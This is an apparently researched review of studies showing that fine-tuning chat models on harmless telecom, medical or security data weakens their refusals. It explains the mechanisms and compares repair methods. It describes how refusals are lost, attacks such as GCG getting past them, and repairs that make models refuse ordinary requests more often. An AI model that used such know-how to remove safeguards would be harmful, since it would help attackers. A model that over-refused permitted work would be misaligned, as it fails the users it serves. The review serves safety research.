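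Zero harmful answers out of 100 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 4%, still far below the 36.7% that Llama-2 reached on DirectHarm after training on TeleData. However, the two prompt sets are not equally difficult. The three Llama-2 models also did much worse on harmful requests from their own fields, a problem that a developer testing them only with the general prompts would have missed. The medical model answered 28.8% of harmful requests in its field, the legal model 17%, and the financial model 8.5%. For Gemma, the figures were 20% in medicine and 71.8% in finance.

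The telecom models showed the opposite pattern, scoring lower on TeleHarm than on DirectHarm in eight of the nine cases. Training may have weakened their refusals less on networks than on other subjects. Or Llama Guard, which was trained on general categories of hazard, may miss some harmful answers about signalling or authentication. Djuhera and colleagues do not report any human check of its verdicts, so it is unclear which explanation is right.

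Chhabra and colleagues give no scores for the original Llama-2 and Gemma chat models on the same prompts, so the 28.8% could be a loss caused by medical training or a weakness that Llama-2 already had.

Nakao and Takemoto (2026), in *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control*, compared specialised models with their originals. They gave models controlling a simulated hospital robot 270 harmful instructions, such as an order to ignore an emergency alarm. The 72 models included 14 medical ones, each paired with the general model it came from. Medical training brought no significant overall safety benefit. The general models had little safety to lose in this setting, since the median open-weight model violated medical ethics in 72.8% of cases, compared with 23.7% for the median commercial one.

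### Models trained on cybersecurity material

Cybersecurity is the field closest to the concern with attacks on infrastructure, and the reported losses in security there are large. *CyberLLMInstruct* (ElZemity, Arief and Li, 2025) fine-tuned seven models on 54,928 pairs of instructions and answers about malware, phishing, denial-of-service attacks and similar subjects, then scored them from 0 (completely vulnerable) to 1 (fully secure) in ten categories of weakness. Every model became less secure in every category. Llama-3.1-8B's score for resistance to prompt injection, in which an attacker manipulates the model through its input, fell from 0.95 to 0.15. The same model's score on a 10,000-question test of cybersecurity knowledge rose from 71% to 88.5%.

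This is weak evidence about harmless technical data such as telecom standards, because the dataset deliberately includes malicious material, such as harmful code. Training a model to answer malicious requests can be expected to make it answer more of them. ElZemity and colleagues also tested with 275 prompts designed to trick a model, whereas TeleHarm uses plain requests. A model could become easier to trick and still refuse plain requests. The results are still a reasonable warning to anyone who wants to train a security assistant on real attack material.

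### What an unsafe mark means

Llama Guard can also misclassify answers from a fine-tuned model. Vishnubhotla and colleagues noticed this when Qwen-3-4B's harmfulness score jumped to 48.7% after training on multiple-choice science questions. The training had led the model to answer even harmful requests with a single letter. Llama Guard marked many of these letters as unsafe even though they gave no harmful help, so a lack of ability was mistaken for a lack of safety. Vishnubhotla and colleagues recommend measuring the coherence of answers alongside their safety. Djuhera and colleagues report no such check, so it is unknown what share of the answers marked unsafe in their study were garbled.

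The choice of prompts or judge can reverse a result. When Vishnubhotla and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on school mathematics, it became safer than the original on one prompt set and less safe on another. In the smallest Llama, harmful answers declined during training according to Llama Guard, but compliance increased according to a judge that checked only for compliance. The telecom study's results agree across three prompt sets, which strengthens its finding, but all three were scored by the same judge.

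Even a coherent and correctly marked answer may not be useful to an attacker. Fraser and colleagues give the example of a model that agrees to write attack code but produces code that is incomplete or doesn't work. One of their own models complied with a request for insults by making a harmless remark about the economy. Djuhera and colleagues print the telecom Llama's answer about destroying a public base station. It is more serious in tone, but the suggestions they show are crude and require no knowledge of telecom standards. They did not check whether any of the unsafe answers in their study were technically correct.

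The rise from 5.5% to 22% means that the judge flagged Llama-3.1's answers about four times as often. It does not show that the model became four times as helpful to an attacker.

### Old models and new ones

The models in the telecom study are old and small by the standards of 2026. Meta released Llama-2 in 2023, and Llama-3.1 and Qwen-2 date from 2024. All three have 7 or 8 billion parameters. Operators and researchers built this year's telecom models from newer ones. OTel 2.0 is based on Gemma 4, and TelecomGPT-R1 is based on Qwen3.5. None of the studies discussed here tests OTel 2.0 or TelecomGPT-R1 with harmful requests.

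More recent tests in other fields only partly cover current models. Vishnubhotla and colleagues include Qwen-3, from 2025. Nakao and Takemoto test general models released up to April 2026, including Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4, but their medical models derive from Llama 3, Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 3. Specialised models come out later than the general models they are built on, and safety research on them comes slightly later still.

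Nakao and Takemoto found that larger and more recent open-weight models generally behaved more safely, so a specialised model from 2026 probably starts with stronger refusals. It may still lose them during specialised training, and size alone offers little protection. The largest model that ElZemity and colleagues trained was the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2, and its prompt injection score fell from 0.85 to 0.20, although they had trained it on malicious material.

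Models that customers tune on a provider's servers may also behave differently. When Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, its scores followed a very different trend from those of the open-weight models, and they suspect that OpenAI applies extra moderation during or after tuning. OpenAI also flagged their account while they ran the test prompts. An operator that runs an open-weight model on its own machines has no outside provider to moderate the model or monitor its use.

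Testing a current telecom model would be fairly easy because TelecomGPT-R1, the Qwen3.5 model it came from, and the TeleHarm prompts are all public. Someone could run the 125 prompts through both models several times, have telecom engineers check a sample of the answers, and report the scores for each of the five categories.

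## Why can harmless technical data weaken refusals?

Researchers knew before the telecom experiments that harmless training data can make a model refuse less. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo on Alpaca, an ordinary set of instructions and answers. They sent the models 330 harmful requests and had GPT-4 grade the answers from 1 to 5. After a single pass through Alpaca, 16.1% of Llama-2's answers received the most harmful grade, up from 0.3%, and 31.8% of GPT-3.5's did, up from 5.5%. Malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning were consistently among the categories where safety declined most.

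Qi and colleagues suggested that the models might be forgetting their safety training, or that training for helpfulness might conflict with it. Later research points to a more specific cause, at least in Llama-2. A refusal depends heavily on the first few words of an answer, and the first few training updates can change those words. Telecom data probably weakens refusals in the same way, but the telecom experiments do not test this directly.

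### Refusals depend on the opening words

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) argue in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* that safety training mostly changes the first few tokens of an answer, which they call shallow safety alignment. Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1% of its answers to harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". The base model, without safety training, gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the same requests. Forcing the base model to begin with "I apologize, but I cannot" reduced this to 2.1%. Ordinary text rarely continues such an opening with instructions, so a model that has learned to produce the opening needs to learn little else to refuse.

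Training does little to teach a model more than how to open with a refusal. People who write example refusals don't write half a harmful answer and then switch to a refusal. In reinforcement learning, a model that already opens with a refusal almost never produces the harmful continuations that training would penalise.

The team measured this shallowness with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which expresses how far apart two sets of probabilities are. At position t in an answer, let Pₜ(v) be the probability that the safety-trained model gives to token v, and Qₜ(v) the probability that the base model gives it after the same prompt and the same preceding tokens. The divergence is

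D(Pₜ ‖ Qₜ) = Σᵥ Pₜ(v) log [Pₜ(v) / Qₜ(v)],

where the sum runs over all possible tokens. It is zero when the two models agree exactly. For an invented example, suppose that only two tokens are possible, one that continues a refusal and one that doesn't. At the first position the safety-trained model gives them 95% and 5%, and the base model gives them 10% and 90%. The divergence is 0.95 log 9.5 + 0.05 log 0.056, or about 2.0 with natural logarithms. Later, after some harmful text, the models might give 30% and 70% against 25% and 75%, a divergence of only 0.006. On real harmful answers, Qi and colleagues found this kind of pattern in both Llama and Gemma, with high values for the first few tokens and much lower ones afterwards.

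Djuhera and colleagues made a similar measurement on TeleHarm prompts, comparing the three telecom versions of Llama-3.1-8B with the base model. Again the divergence was high for the first few tokens and then fell quickly. They call this a "token-level-proof" that telecom training degrades safety, but an ordinary chat model also differs from its base model mainly in the first few tokens, so the pattern alone doesn't show what the telecom training changed. In the example above, a telecom model whose chance of refusing had fallen from 95% to 55% would still have a first-token divergence of 0.63, about a hundred times the later value. To show the effect of telecom training, they would also need to measure the original Llama-3.1 chat model against the same base model on the same prompts and compare the results.

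Of the three telecom models, the one trained on TSpecLLM's 80 examples stayed furthest from the base model, followed by the TeleQnA model and then the TeleData model, so more telecom data seems to have brought the model closer to its state before safety training. But the TSpecLLM and TeleQnA models had the same harmfulness score on TeleHarm. The divergence counts any difference in wording, including a telecom style of answering, so it is only a rough guide to refusals.

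More recent research suggests that shallowness comes from common training methods and could be avoided. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that staged safety training suppressed unsafe answers about three times as strongly in total as standard training on preferred and rejected answers, and that the gain continued well past the opening of the answer. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reports that a model's internal activations distinguish harmful from harmless text more clearly as an answer grows longer. The distinction is hard to detect in the activations at the answer's own words, but much clearer at the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn. A model can therefore continue an answer even when its activations indicate that the answer is harmful.

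If refusals are fragile because safety training is shallow, deeper safety training should make them weaken less under harmless fine-tuning. Qi and colleagues gave Llama-2 extra training on 256 harmful requests. About half the time, the refusal it was trained on began partway through a harmful answer. They then fine-tuned the model on Samsum, a set of chat summaries. It gave harmful answers 2.1% of the time, compared with 23.4% for the ordinary Llama-2 after the same fine-tuning. The result fits the prediction, but the extra training also included ordinary refusals, which could account for part of the difference.

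### The first updates do most of the damage

Qi and colleagues hypothesise that harmless training data can weaken refusals, even though it contains none, because it changes how a model begins its replies. Chat training makes Llama-2 assign a high probability to openings like "Sure, I'd be happy to help!" when a request is harmless. The summaries and database queries in the new data start with the content itself, so the model gives their first words a low probability. If that probability, p, is 0.001, the loss, −log p, is 6.9, compared with 0.7 for a probability of 0.5. The first words therefore cause unusually large updates, which may also affect the openings of refusals because they occupy the same positions.

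Most of the rise in harmful answers came in the first ten updates, which supports this. On Samsum, ten updates raised Llama-2's rate of harmful answers from 1.5% to 22.1%, and more than 600 updates raised it only to 25.5%, so the first ten caused 86% of the rise. On a set of database queries, ten updates raised the rate to 13.6% and the full run raised it to 14.9%, so the first ten caused 90%.

An even better test used the same data and changed only the start of training. It added a learning-rate warm-up, in which the first updates are very small and later ones grow to full size. With a warm-up over ten updates, the rate of harmful answers fell from 23.4% to 3.8% after training on Samsum, and from 15.4% to 3.3% after training on the database queries. Performance on the two tasks did not suffer. The same data therefore weakened refusals much more when training began abruptly. The warm-up did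 not help when the training data consisted of openly harmful answers, where the rate was about 89% with or without it.

Training settings also matter. In the 2023 experiments, Qi and colleagues found that a higher learning rate and smaller batches (fewer examples averaged in each update) generally led to more harmful answers. They suspected that large and unstable updates were the cause. More passes through the data did not necessarily lead to more harmful answers.

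The effect of training on harmless data can depend heavily on the set-up. When the shallow-alignment team trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the model gave harmful answers to only 3.3% of requests. He, Xia and Henderson (2024), in *What is in Your Safe Data?*, trained the same model on 100 random GSM8K problems and got 41%. Their learning rate was two and a half times as high and their batches were less than a third of the size. They also used a different judge and different harmful requests, so the settings may not explain the whole gap, but neither figure alone is enough to call GSM8K safe or unsafe.

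In the shallow-alignment experiments, harmless training raised Gemma-1.1-7B's rate of harmful answers only from 1.8% to at most 2.9%. Gemma's refusals might be sturdier than Llama-2's, but its learning rate was a quarter of Llama-2's, so the training might simply have changed it less.

Djuhera and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.0001, five times as high as the one in the Llama-2 experiments above, and mention no warm-up. The two rates are not directly comparable, because two of the telecom team's repair methods use LoRA, which usually needs a higher rate than full fine-tuning. Still, early damage could plausibly explain the surprising effect of TSpecLLM. Training on its 80 examples took only about a dozen updates, and when Llama-2 was trained on Samsum, most of the rise in harmful answers came in the first ten. Early damage can't explain everything, since the much longer training on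 TeleData raised the harmfulness scores considerably further. Repeating both runs with a warm-up would show how much of the damage to the telecom models' safety is avoidable, although the TSpecLLM run would have to be longer so that the warm-up did not take up most of it.

### Lists and mathematics

Some harmless examples do much more damage than others, even with the same settings. He and colleagues explain this with gradients. The gradient of the loss on an example is the direction in which a small change to the weights would increase that loss fastest, and training moves the weights the opposite way. If one update on a harmless example z changes the weights θ to θ′, the loss on a harmful example z′ falls by approximately

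ℓ(z′; θ) − ℓ(z′; θ′) ≈ η ⟨∇ℓ(z; θ), ∇ℓ(z′; θ)⟩,

where η is the learning rate and the angle brackets multiply the two gradients component by component and add up the results. If the sum is positive, learning the harmless answer also makes the harmful answer more likely. If it is negative, the harmful answer becomes less likely. The formula holds only for a small step, so it describes the start of training better than the end.

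The team compared gradients by their cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones. Average similarity to harmful examples was slightly positive for lists (0.05) and GSM8K maths problems (0.01), and slightly negative for random Alpaca examples (−0.04). Llama-2 gave harmful answers to 13% of requests after training on 100 random Alpaca examples, 39.4% after training on 100 lists, and 56.3% after training on 100 calculations and unit conversions.

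The similarity values do not predict the damage very well. GSM8K problems did about as much harm as lists, despite being much less similar to harmful examples. When the team ranked examples only by their similarity to harmful ones, the lowest-ranked Alpaca examples did slightly more damage than the highest-ranked. In the Dolly dataset, the lowest-ranked did about ten times as much. The ranking predicted damage only when it also accounted for how closely an example resembled safe answers to the same harmful requests. A harmless example may do damage because it pushes the weights away from refusals, whether or not it pushes them towards anything harmful.

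The best evidence about format comes from a simpler experiment, in which He and colleagues rewrote the answers in 100 random Alpaca examples as lists, for instance by putting "1." at the start. The share of harmful answers rose from 13% to 55.5%, averaged over five training runs. The runs varied by several percentage points, but the 42.5-point difference has a standard error of only about 4.5. The subject matter can't explain this increase, since the questions and most of the wording stayed the same. But the rewriting also changed the first token of each answer, so the experiment doesn't show whether the list layout mattered or only the opening. He and colleagues also found gradients more informative when they considered only the first ten tokens of an answer.

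### The missing telecom experiment

Telecom documents are full of lists, tables and formulas, and Djuhera and colleagues conclude that "format-level properties alone are sufficient to trigger degradation". Their experiments do not support this, because the three datasets differ in much besides format and the team did not train on the same telecom content in two formats. The claim may well be true, but the evidence for it comes from He and colleagues, who rewrote Alpaca, a dataset of general instructions.

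Four small datasets could separate the effect of list formatting from that of telecom content. Researchers would answer 100 telecom questions and 100 questions about everyday subjects, writing each answer once in plain sentences and once as a list, with the same facts and about the same length. They would then train copies of one chat model on each dataset, with identical settings and several random seeds, and test every copy on both TeleHarm and general harmful requests. If lists weakened refusals more than sentences did in both subjects, format would be a cause. If telecom answers weakened refusals more than everyday ones did in both formats, something about telecom content would matter as well. Only a comparison of all four datasets would show whether lists are especially damaging in telecom.

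Researchers could also test a version of each list that begins with the chat model's usual friendly opening. If training on that version did little harm to refusals, the cause would be the missing opening rather than the list, and developers could fix the problem by adding a sentence to each training answer. Researchers could test tables the same way. Formulas are harder to test because writing one out in words changes what the model has to learn.

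The experiment would need more repetition than is usual in this field. If scores varied between runs with a standard deviation of five points, it would take about 17 runs of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of five points. That many runs is feasible because each uses only 100 examples.

### What changes inside the model

The experiments so far concern a model's data and its answers. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, looked at what happens in between. As a model processes a prompt, each layer produces a long list of numbers for every token, called its activations. The team averaged these for harmful prompts and for harmless ones, and took the difference:

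r = (1/|H|) Σ a(p) over p in H − (1/|B|) Σ a(p) over p in B.

Here H is a set of 128 harmful prompts, B is a set of 128 harmless ones, and a(p) is the activation at one layer and one position just after the user's request. Each combination of layer and position gives a different r, and the team kept the one with the clearest effect on refusal. They did this for 13 chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. Adding r to the activations made the models refuse harmless requests. Gemma 7B, for example, declined to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

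Fine-tuning can weaken this signal without any harmful data. Suppose that a layer multiplies its input x by a weight matrix W, and that LoRA changes W to W + γAB. The strength of the output along the refusal direction changes from r·Wx to

r·Wx + γ r·ABx.

Training on telecom answers adjusts A and B so that the model predicts those answers better. This goal does not keep the added term at zero for harmful prompts, and a negative term weakens the signal to refuse. Changes in earlier layers also alter x, so the signal can weaken even where W stays the same.

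Chhabra and colleagues observed such a loss in the medical version of Llama-2-7B-Chat. In the layer they examined, harmful and harmless prompts had become harder to tell apart, and the refusal signal had lost roughly a quarter of its strength. Almost all of that loss came from earlier layers, which passed on a weaker signal, rather than from the layer's own weights. Yet the model still refused every plain harmful request in the general test, while answering some of the harmful medical ones.

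One possible reason is that a model refuses whenever the signal is above some threshold. If, for example, the threshold were 2.5 and fine-tuning reduced the signal by a quarter, a signal of 6 would fall to 4.5 and the model would still refuse, but a signal of 3 would fall to 2.25 and the model would answer. Fine-tuning could then remove refusals of borderline or technical requests but leave refusals of blatant ones intact, and general test prompts would miss the loss. This remains a guess, because the original Llama-2 may have answered the same medical requests.

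*RefusalGuard* tracked the signal during training. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, harmful prompts produced less and less activation in the refusal directions, and the directions rotated. The paper concludes that ordinary forgetting does not adequately explain the loss of refusals. But the training data in this analysis was ten harmful examples, which directly reward compliance. Telecom data might damage the same structure more slowly or in a different way.

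Treating refusal as a single direction is also a simplification. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compares 11 kinds of refusal and finds a different direction for each, although the directions for safety refusals are closer to one another than to those for refusals over a lack of ability. *Minionese* (2026) summarises research from 2025 that separates recognising harm from refusing, so a model can represent a request as harmful and still comply. A telecom model that answers a question about sabotaging a mast may therefore have lost only the link between recognising the harm and refusing.

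### Is it simply forgetting?

Neural networks tend to lose a skill when they train on data that does not exercise it, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Telecom data contains no refusals, so forgetting is a plausible explanation for why training on it weakens them. If forgetting were the whole explanation, refusals should weaken steadily with more training, and any data without refusals should have a similar effect.

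Neither expectation fits the evidence well. Most of the loss in Llama-2 came within ten updates, and rewriting the same answers as lists quadrupled the rate of harmful answers. Simple forgetting also doesn't explain why training on a model's own answers did much less damage in the control by Fraser and colleagues. A model already gives its own answers a high probability, so they cause only small updates. It is harder to rule out a looser kind of forgetting, in which any large update disturbs whatever the data doesn't rehearse. The loss of signal in the medical model's early layers would fit this.

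The other explanations are largely compatible, because they describe different parts of one process. A training answer that starts with "1." differs from the model's usual opening, so it causes a large update. A high learning rate without a warm-up makes that update larger. The update weakens the refusal signal, which Arditi and colleagues measured just before the answer begins, and the model is then less likely to open with "I cannot". No experiment has yet tested all these steps in a telecom model.

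Testing other kinds of refusal could separate some of the causes. Chat models also start replies with "I cannot" when they lack an ability, such as looking up today's weather. If large updates disturb these opening words, telecom training should weaken both kinds of refusal. If telecom data acts mainly by resembling harmful examples, the model should help with attacks more often but still decline tasks it can't do.

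Another test would be to measure what share of the change in a model's activations lies along the refusal directions, as *RefusalGuard* does. Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 numbers in each activation, so a random change would have a share of about 1/√4096, or 1.6%, along any single direction. A share near 1.6% after telecom training would suggest general drift that happens to affect refusals. A much larger share would mean that learning telecom answers specifically alters the part of the model that produces refusals.

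## Can refusals be kept or restored after specialisation?

In published tests, developers restored most of a telecom model's lost refusals while reducing its telecom accuracy only slightly. Developers can add refusals to the training data, adjust the weights after training, or limit what training can change. At least one of these methods may also make a model refuse many ordinary requests, and none of them prevents someone who has the weights from removing the refusals again.

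Careful training alone may not be enough to preserve refusals. A warm-up largely protected Llama-2-7B-Chat in the experiments on shallow alignment. But in *SafeMERGE* (Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues, 2025), the same model's harmfulness score on the DirectHarm prompts rose from 5% to 27.8% after LoRA fine-tuning on school mathematics, even with a warm-up of 64 updates.

### Mixing refusals into the training data

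The simplest method, SafeInstruct, adds harmful questions paired with refusals to the field's training questions and answers. Training then proceeds as usual, but some updates make refusals more likely.

In the telecom study, Djuhera and colleagues took refusals from a general safety dataset that Federico Bianchi and colleagues had published. They added 2,500 to TeleData, 1,000 to TeleQnA and 10 to TSpecLLM. The 2,500 were only about 0.4% of TeleData's size, but adding them reduced Llama-2's TeleHarm score from 28% to 5.5%, and its telecom accuracy stayed at 38.7%. Adding ten refusals to TSpecLLM reduced its TeleHarm score from 14% to 4.5%. If refusals depend mainly on an answer's opening words, it makes sense that a few examples are enough to preserve them.

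Adding a small number of refusals to the training data does not always help. In the SafeMERGE paper, Djuhera and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2 on PubMedQA, a set of biomedical questions. The model scored 12.5% on DirectHarm, where lower is safer, without added refusals, 26% with 100 and 12.2% with 2,500. The paper does not explain the initial rise. Scores fell steadily between 100 and 2,500 refusals, so the run without any may have scored low by chance. Either way, a developer can't assume that a fixed number of refusals will work.

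SafeInstruct also has to happen during training. A company that has already specialised its model must repeat the training or add another round.

### Repairing the layers that have drifted

SafeLoRA and SafeMERGE work on a model that has already been fine-tuned. *Safe LoRA* (Hsu, Lin and Yu, 2024) proposes the former as a small patch to ordinary LoRA, and reports that the patch kept a model about as safe as the original even after fine-tuning on purely malicious data.

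Both methods start by estimating what safety training changed. For each layer that LoRA adapted, they subtract the weights of the base model from those of the chat model:

V = W(chat) − W(base).

They then build a matrix that picks out the part of any other change that lies in the same directions as V:

C = V Vᵀ / ‖V‖,

where ‖V‖ is the square root of the sum of V's squared entries. Let ΔW be the change that telecom training made to the layer. The cosine between ΔW and CΔW shows how much of the telecom change lies in those directions:

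ρ = ⟨ΔW, CΔW⟩ / (‖ΔW‖ ‖CΔW‖).

If ρ is below a threshold τ, the methods treat the layer as unsafe. SafeLoRA replaces its change with CΔW. SafeMERGE instead blends it with the change ΔW(safe) from a second copy of the chat model, which the developer has fine-tuned only on refusals:

ΔW(merged) = α ΔW + (1 − α) ΔW(safe).

An invented layer with only two weights shows the difference. Suppose that safety training raised the first weight by 1 and left the second alone, so V = (1, 0), and C keeps the first number of any change and sets the second to zero. Telecom training changed the weights by ΔW = (1, 2). Then CΔW = (1, 0) and

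ρ = 1 / √(1² + 2²) ≈ 0.45,

which is below a threshold of 0.6. SafeLoRA changes the update to (1, 0) and so discards everything that telecom training did to the second weight. If the safe model's update is (2, 0) and α is 0.7, SafeMERGE produces

0.7 × (1, 2) + 0.3 × (2, 0) = (1.3, 1.4).

This keeps 70% of the change to the second weight. The merged update has a ρ of about 0.68 and would pass the test.

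The test can't detect updates that are "opposed to the safety direction", although the SafeMERGE paper describes it as catching them. Reversing every sign in ΔW also reverses CΔW, so ρ stays the same. In the invented layer, an update of (−2, 1) has a ρ of 0.89 and passes easily, although it more than undoes what safety training added to the first weight. The test therefore identifies changes that lie outside the directions of V, but doesn't show whether a change along them strengthens or weakens refusals.

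The papers' name for these directions, "safety subspace", is also too narrow. The difference between a chat model and its base model includes not only refusals but everything else that chat training taught, such as a friendly tone and the habit of answering questions.

The selection still seems useful in practice. When Djuhera and colleagues chose layers by the size of the change instead of its direction, Llama-3.1's accuracy in school mathematics fell from 78.2% to 42.1%, and its DirectHarm score was 17.4%. With the cosine test, the figures were 78.5% and 8.8%. Accuracy also fell, from 77% to 65.7%, when they merged all the weights of a mathematics-tuned Qwen-2.5 with those of the ordinary chat model. With SafeMERGE, which changed 34 of the 56 adapted matrices, it was 78.4%. Merging the same number of randomly chosen matrices would show how much of this benefit comes from the cosine test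 and how much from changing fewer matrices.

### How well the repairs worked on telecom models

All three methods brought the TeleHarm scores close to those of the original chat models. The results after training on TeleData, the largest dataset, were:

| Model | Original | After telecom training | SafeInstruct | SafeLoRA | SafeMERGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 2.3% | 28.0% | 5.5% | 6.5% | 3.5% |
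| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 5.5% | 22.0% | 6.5% | 7.2% | 5.2% |
| Qwen-2-7B-Instruct | 7.0% | 26.0% | 8.2% | 9.5% | 6.5% |

With SafeMERGE, Llama-2's telecom accuracy fell only from 38.7% to 38.5%. Across all nine combinations of model and dataset, SafeMERGE never lowered accuracy by more than 0.7 points, while SafeLoRA lowered it by up to 2.5. SafeLoRA's larger losses fit the arithmetic above, since the method discards part of what the model learned.

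SafeMERGE had the lowest harmfulness score in all 27 comparisons across the three prompt sets, followed each time by SafeInstruct and then SafeLoRA. This order is too consistent to be due to the experts' choice of prompts, although individual gaps are small. With 125 prompts, the 95% interval for SafeMERGE's 3.5% score on Llama-2 is about 1% to 8%, which includes the scores of the other two methods.

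The comparison may still favour SafeMERGE. Djuhera and colleagues, most of whom also helped invent SafeMERGE, tried a range of thresholds and merge weights and kept the settings with the best balance of safety and accuracy, usually a threshold of about 0.6 and a merge weight of 0.7. They don't mention using separate prompts to choose these settings. If they used the test prompts, the results would make the method look better than it is, and this effect could be larger for SafeMERGE because it has two settings to adjust and SafeLoRA has one.

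The repairs were less complete for the two Tele-LLMs, whose instruction tuning had no explicit safety examples. For these models, SafeInstruct meant one more pass of instruction tuning with 2,500 refusals added. The TeleHarm scores were:

| Model | Reference chat model | Telecom version | SafeInstruct | SafeLoRA | SafeMERGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 6.5% | 43.8% | 13.9% | 17.5% | 9.4% |
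| Gemma-2B | 5.5% | 50.0% | 12.7% | 14.4% | 8.7% |

Even after the best repair, both models were less safe than the chat models that Meta and Google had released. A likely reason is that the Tele-LLMs came from base models, so the repair had to supply nearly all of their safety training. It did so with a few thousand refusals, which is much less safety training than a large company gives its chat models. A fine-tuned chat model probably still has most of its safety training, so a repair only has to revive it.

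One step in this second experiment is hard to reproduce. Djuhera and colleagues say that they extracted "LoRA layers" from the Tele-LLMs, but the Tele-LLMs team had updated all the weights without LoRA. A researcher can approximate a full update with two thin matrices, and the result depends on how thin they are. Djuhera and colleagues don't explain how they extracted the layers.

### Do telecom models need telecom refusals?

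The refusals in these experiments covered harmful requests in general. Djuhera and colleagues also added some about telecoms, including one for their example request about destroying a base station, and saw no notable gain. They conclude that general refusals carry over well to telecoms.

This would be convenient, because a company could use public safety data instead of writing its own. But the test had little room to show a gain, because with general refusals alone, the fine-tuned models already scored between 4.5% and 8.7% on TeleHarm. A fall from 5.5% to 3% would mean about three fewer unsafe answers out of 125. The paper gives no figures for the added refusals, so readers can't tell whether the scores moved slightly or not at all.

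The medical version of Llama-2 refused blatantly harmful requests but answered many harmful medical ones. If telecoms has requests that only a specialist would recognise as dangerous, a telecoms model may likewise answer them even if it refuses blatant ones, and a judge model trained on general hazards may miss them too.

### Writing the refusal direction back into the weights

Chhabra and colleagues propose a repair called SPECTRA, which needs no training. It uses the refusal direction r from the original chat model to alter one layer of the specialised model.

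The method first runs harmful prompts through the specialised model and records the outputs of a weight matrix W in that layer. A standard decomposition finds the directions in which these outputs are largest. Let Π be the matrix that keeps the part of an output along those directions and removes the rest. The new weights are

W′ = W + α r rᵀ Π W,

where α sets the strength of the repair. An input x that used to produce the output h = Wx now produces

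h′ = h + α (r · Πh) r.

The amount added depends on the number in brackets, which measures how strongly the filtered output already points towards refusal. This number is usually large for harmful prompts and small for harmless ones, so the same change to the weights mainly affects harmful prompts.

In the earlier threshold example, a model refuses when its refusal signal is above 2.5, and fine-tuning has reduced the signal for one harmful request from 3 to 2.25. If r has length 1, α is 0.2 and Π leaves the signal intact, the update raises it to 2.25 + 0.2 × 2.25 = 2.7, and the model refuses again. The signal for a harmless request rises only from 0.1 to 0.12. The example also suggests that SPECTRA would do little for a technical request that the model doesn't detect as harmful, because the method only amplifies whatever signal remains.

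Chhabra and colleagues attribute the selectivity to the filter Π, which they describe as low-rank. But in their experiments on Llama-2, Π kept 2,096 of 4,096 dimensions in the medical and financial versions and 3,096 in the legal version. A filter that keeps half or three quarters of the dimensions can't by itself make the update vanish for harmless prompts. The choice of refusal direction, r, seems to matter more. In the medical model, the update was strongly selective at the end of the prompt when they used the original model's refusal direction, but only weakly selective when they used the specialised model's own.

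They tested SPECTRA on medical, legal and financial models, but not on telecom ones. For each model they measured the share of harmful requests from its own field that it answered. They also sent it 1,000 ordinary instructions to see how many it wrongly refused, and did the same with SafeMERGE for comparison:

| Model | Harmful answers before | Harmful answers after SPECTRA | Change in false refusals, SPECTRA | Change in false refusals, SafeMERGE |
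|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2, medicine | 28.8% | 11.6% | +0.2 points | +14.4 points |
| Llama-2, law | 17.0% | 6.5% | −0.8 | +19.1 |
| Llama-2, finance | 8.5% | 7.0% | +0.1 | +13.7 |
| Gemma-2, medicine | 20.0% | 5.4% | +0.3 | +11.2 |
| Gemma-2, finance | 71.8% | 7.0% | +1.3 | +16.4 |

SPECTRA's gains are uneven. The financial Llama-2 gave two fewer harmful answers out of 142. SPECTRA helped more against GCG, an automated attack that alters the prompt to get past refusals, but the attack still worked 47% of the time on the financial Llama-2, down from 62%, and 43% of the time on the legal one, down from 66%. On the repaired Gemma models, it worked at most 1% of the time. The models kept their knowledge of each field, and the largest loss in general ability was five points on one reading test, for the financial Gemma.

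The most worrying result for SafeMERGE is the rise in false refusals. It averaged 15 points, which means the repaired models refused roughly one more ordinary request in every seven. Engineers would soon stop using such a model, or switch to one without the repair. Djuhera and colleagues found that SafeMERGE preserves accuracy in their telecom models, but they did not measure whether those models also refused more ordinary requests.

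But results in the SafeMERGE paper suggest otherwise. The merged models scored about as well as before on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions about the form of its answer. A model that had started to refuse a seventh of ordinary requests should have scored noticeably lower. Chhabra and colleagues used different models, don't describe how they set SafeMERGE's threshold and merge weight, and were testing a rival to their own method. Someone with no stake in either method could check this by running the same 1,000 instructions through the repaired telecom models.

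SPECTRA's low rate of false refusals was measured on 1,000 instructions from Alpaca, which consists of everyday tasks, so it provides little evidence about how often defenders would be refused. A security engineer's question about how attackers abuse a signalling protocol is much closer to the requests a model should refuse, and a repair that strengthens refusals is most likely to cause false refusals on questions like this.

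### Protecting refusals during training

*RefusalGuard* (2026) aims to prevent the damage. It leaves the original model's weights fixed and trains small modules that edit its activations. Before training, it identifies a few refusal directions in the original model. During training, it minimises

L = L(task) + λ × average of ‖P(h′ − h)‖²,

where h is an activation before the edit, h′ is the same activation after it, and P keeps only the part of the edit that lies in the refusal directions. The first term rewards good answers in the new field. The second penalises edits that touch the refusal directions, and λ sets the size of the penalty. The model remains free to learn in all the other directions, of which there are thousands.

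The paper compares RefusalGuard with ordinary LoRA on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. After LoRA training on medical exam questions, the model complied with 33% to 38% of harmful requests, depending on the prompt set. With RefusalGuard it complied with 4% to 5.2%, and its accuracy on the medical questions was 77.5% instead of 79.2%. Training on general instructions and on school mathematics gave similar results, with accuracy losses of 2.3 and 1.7 points.

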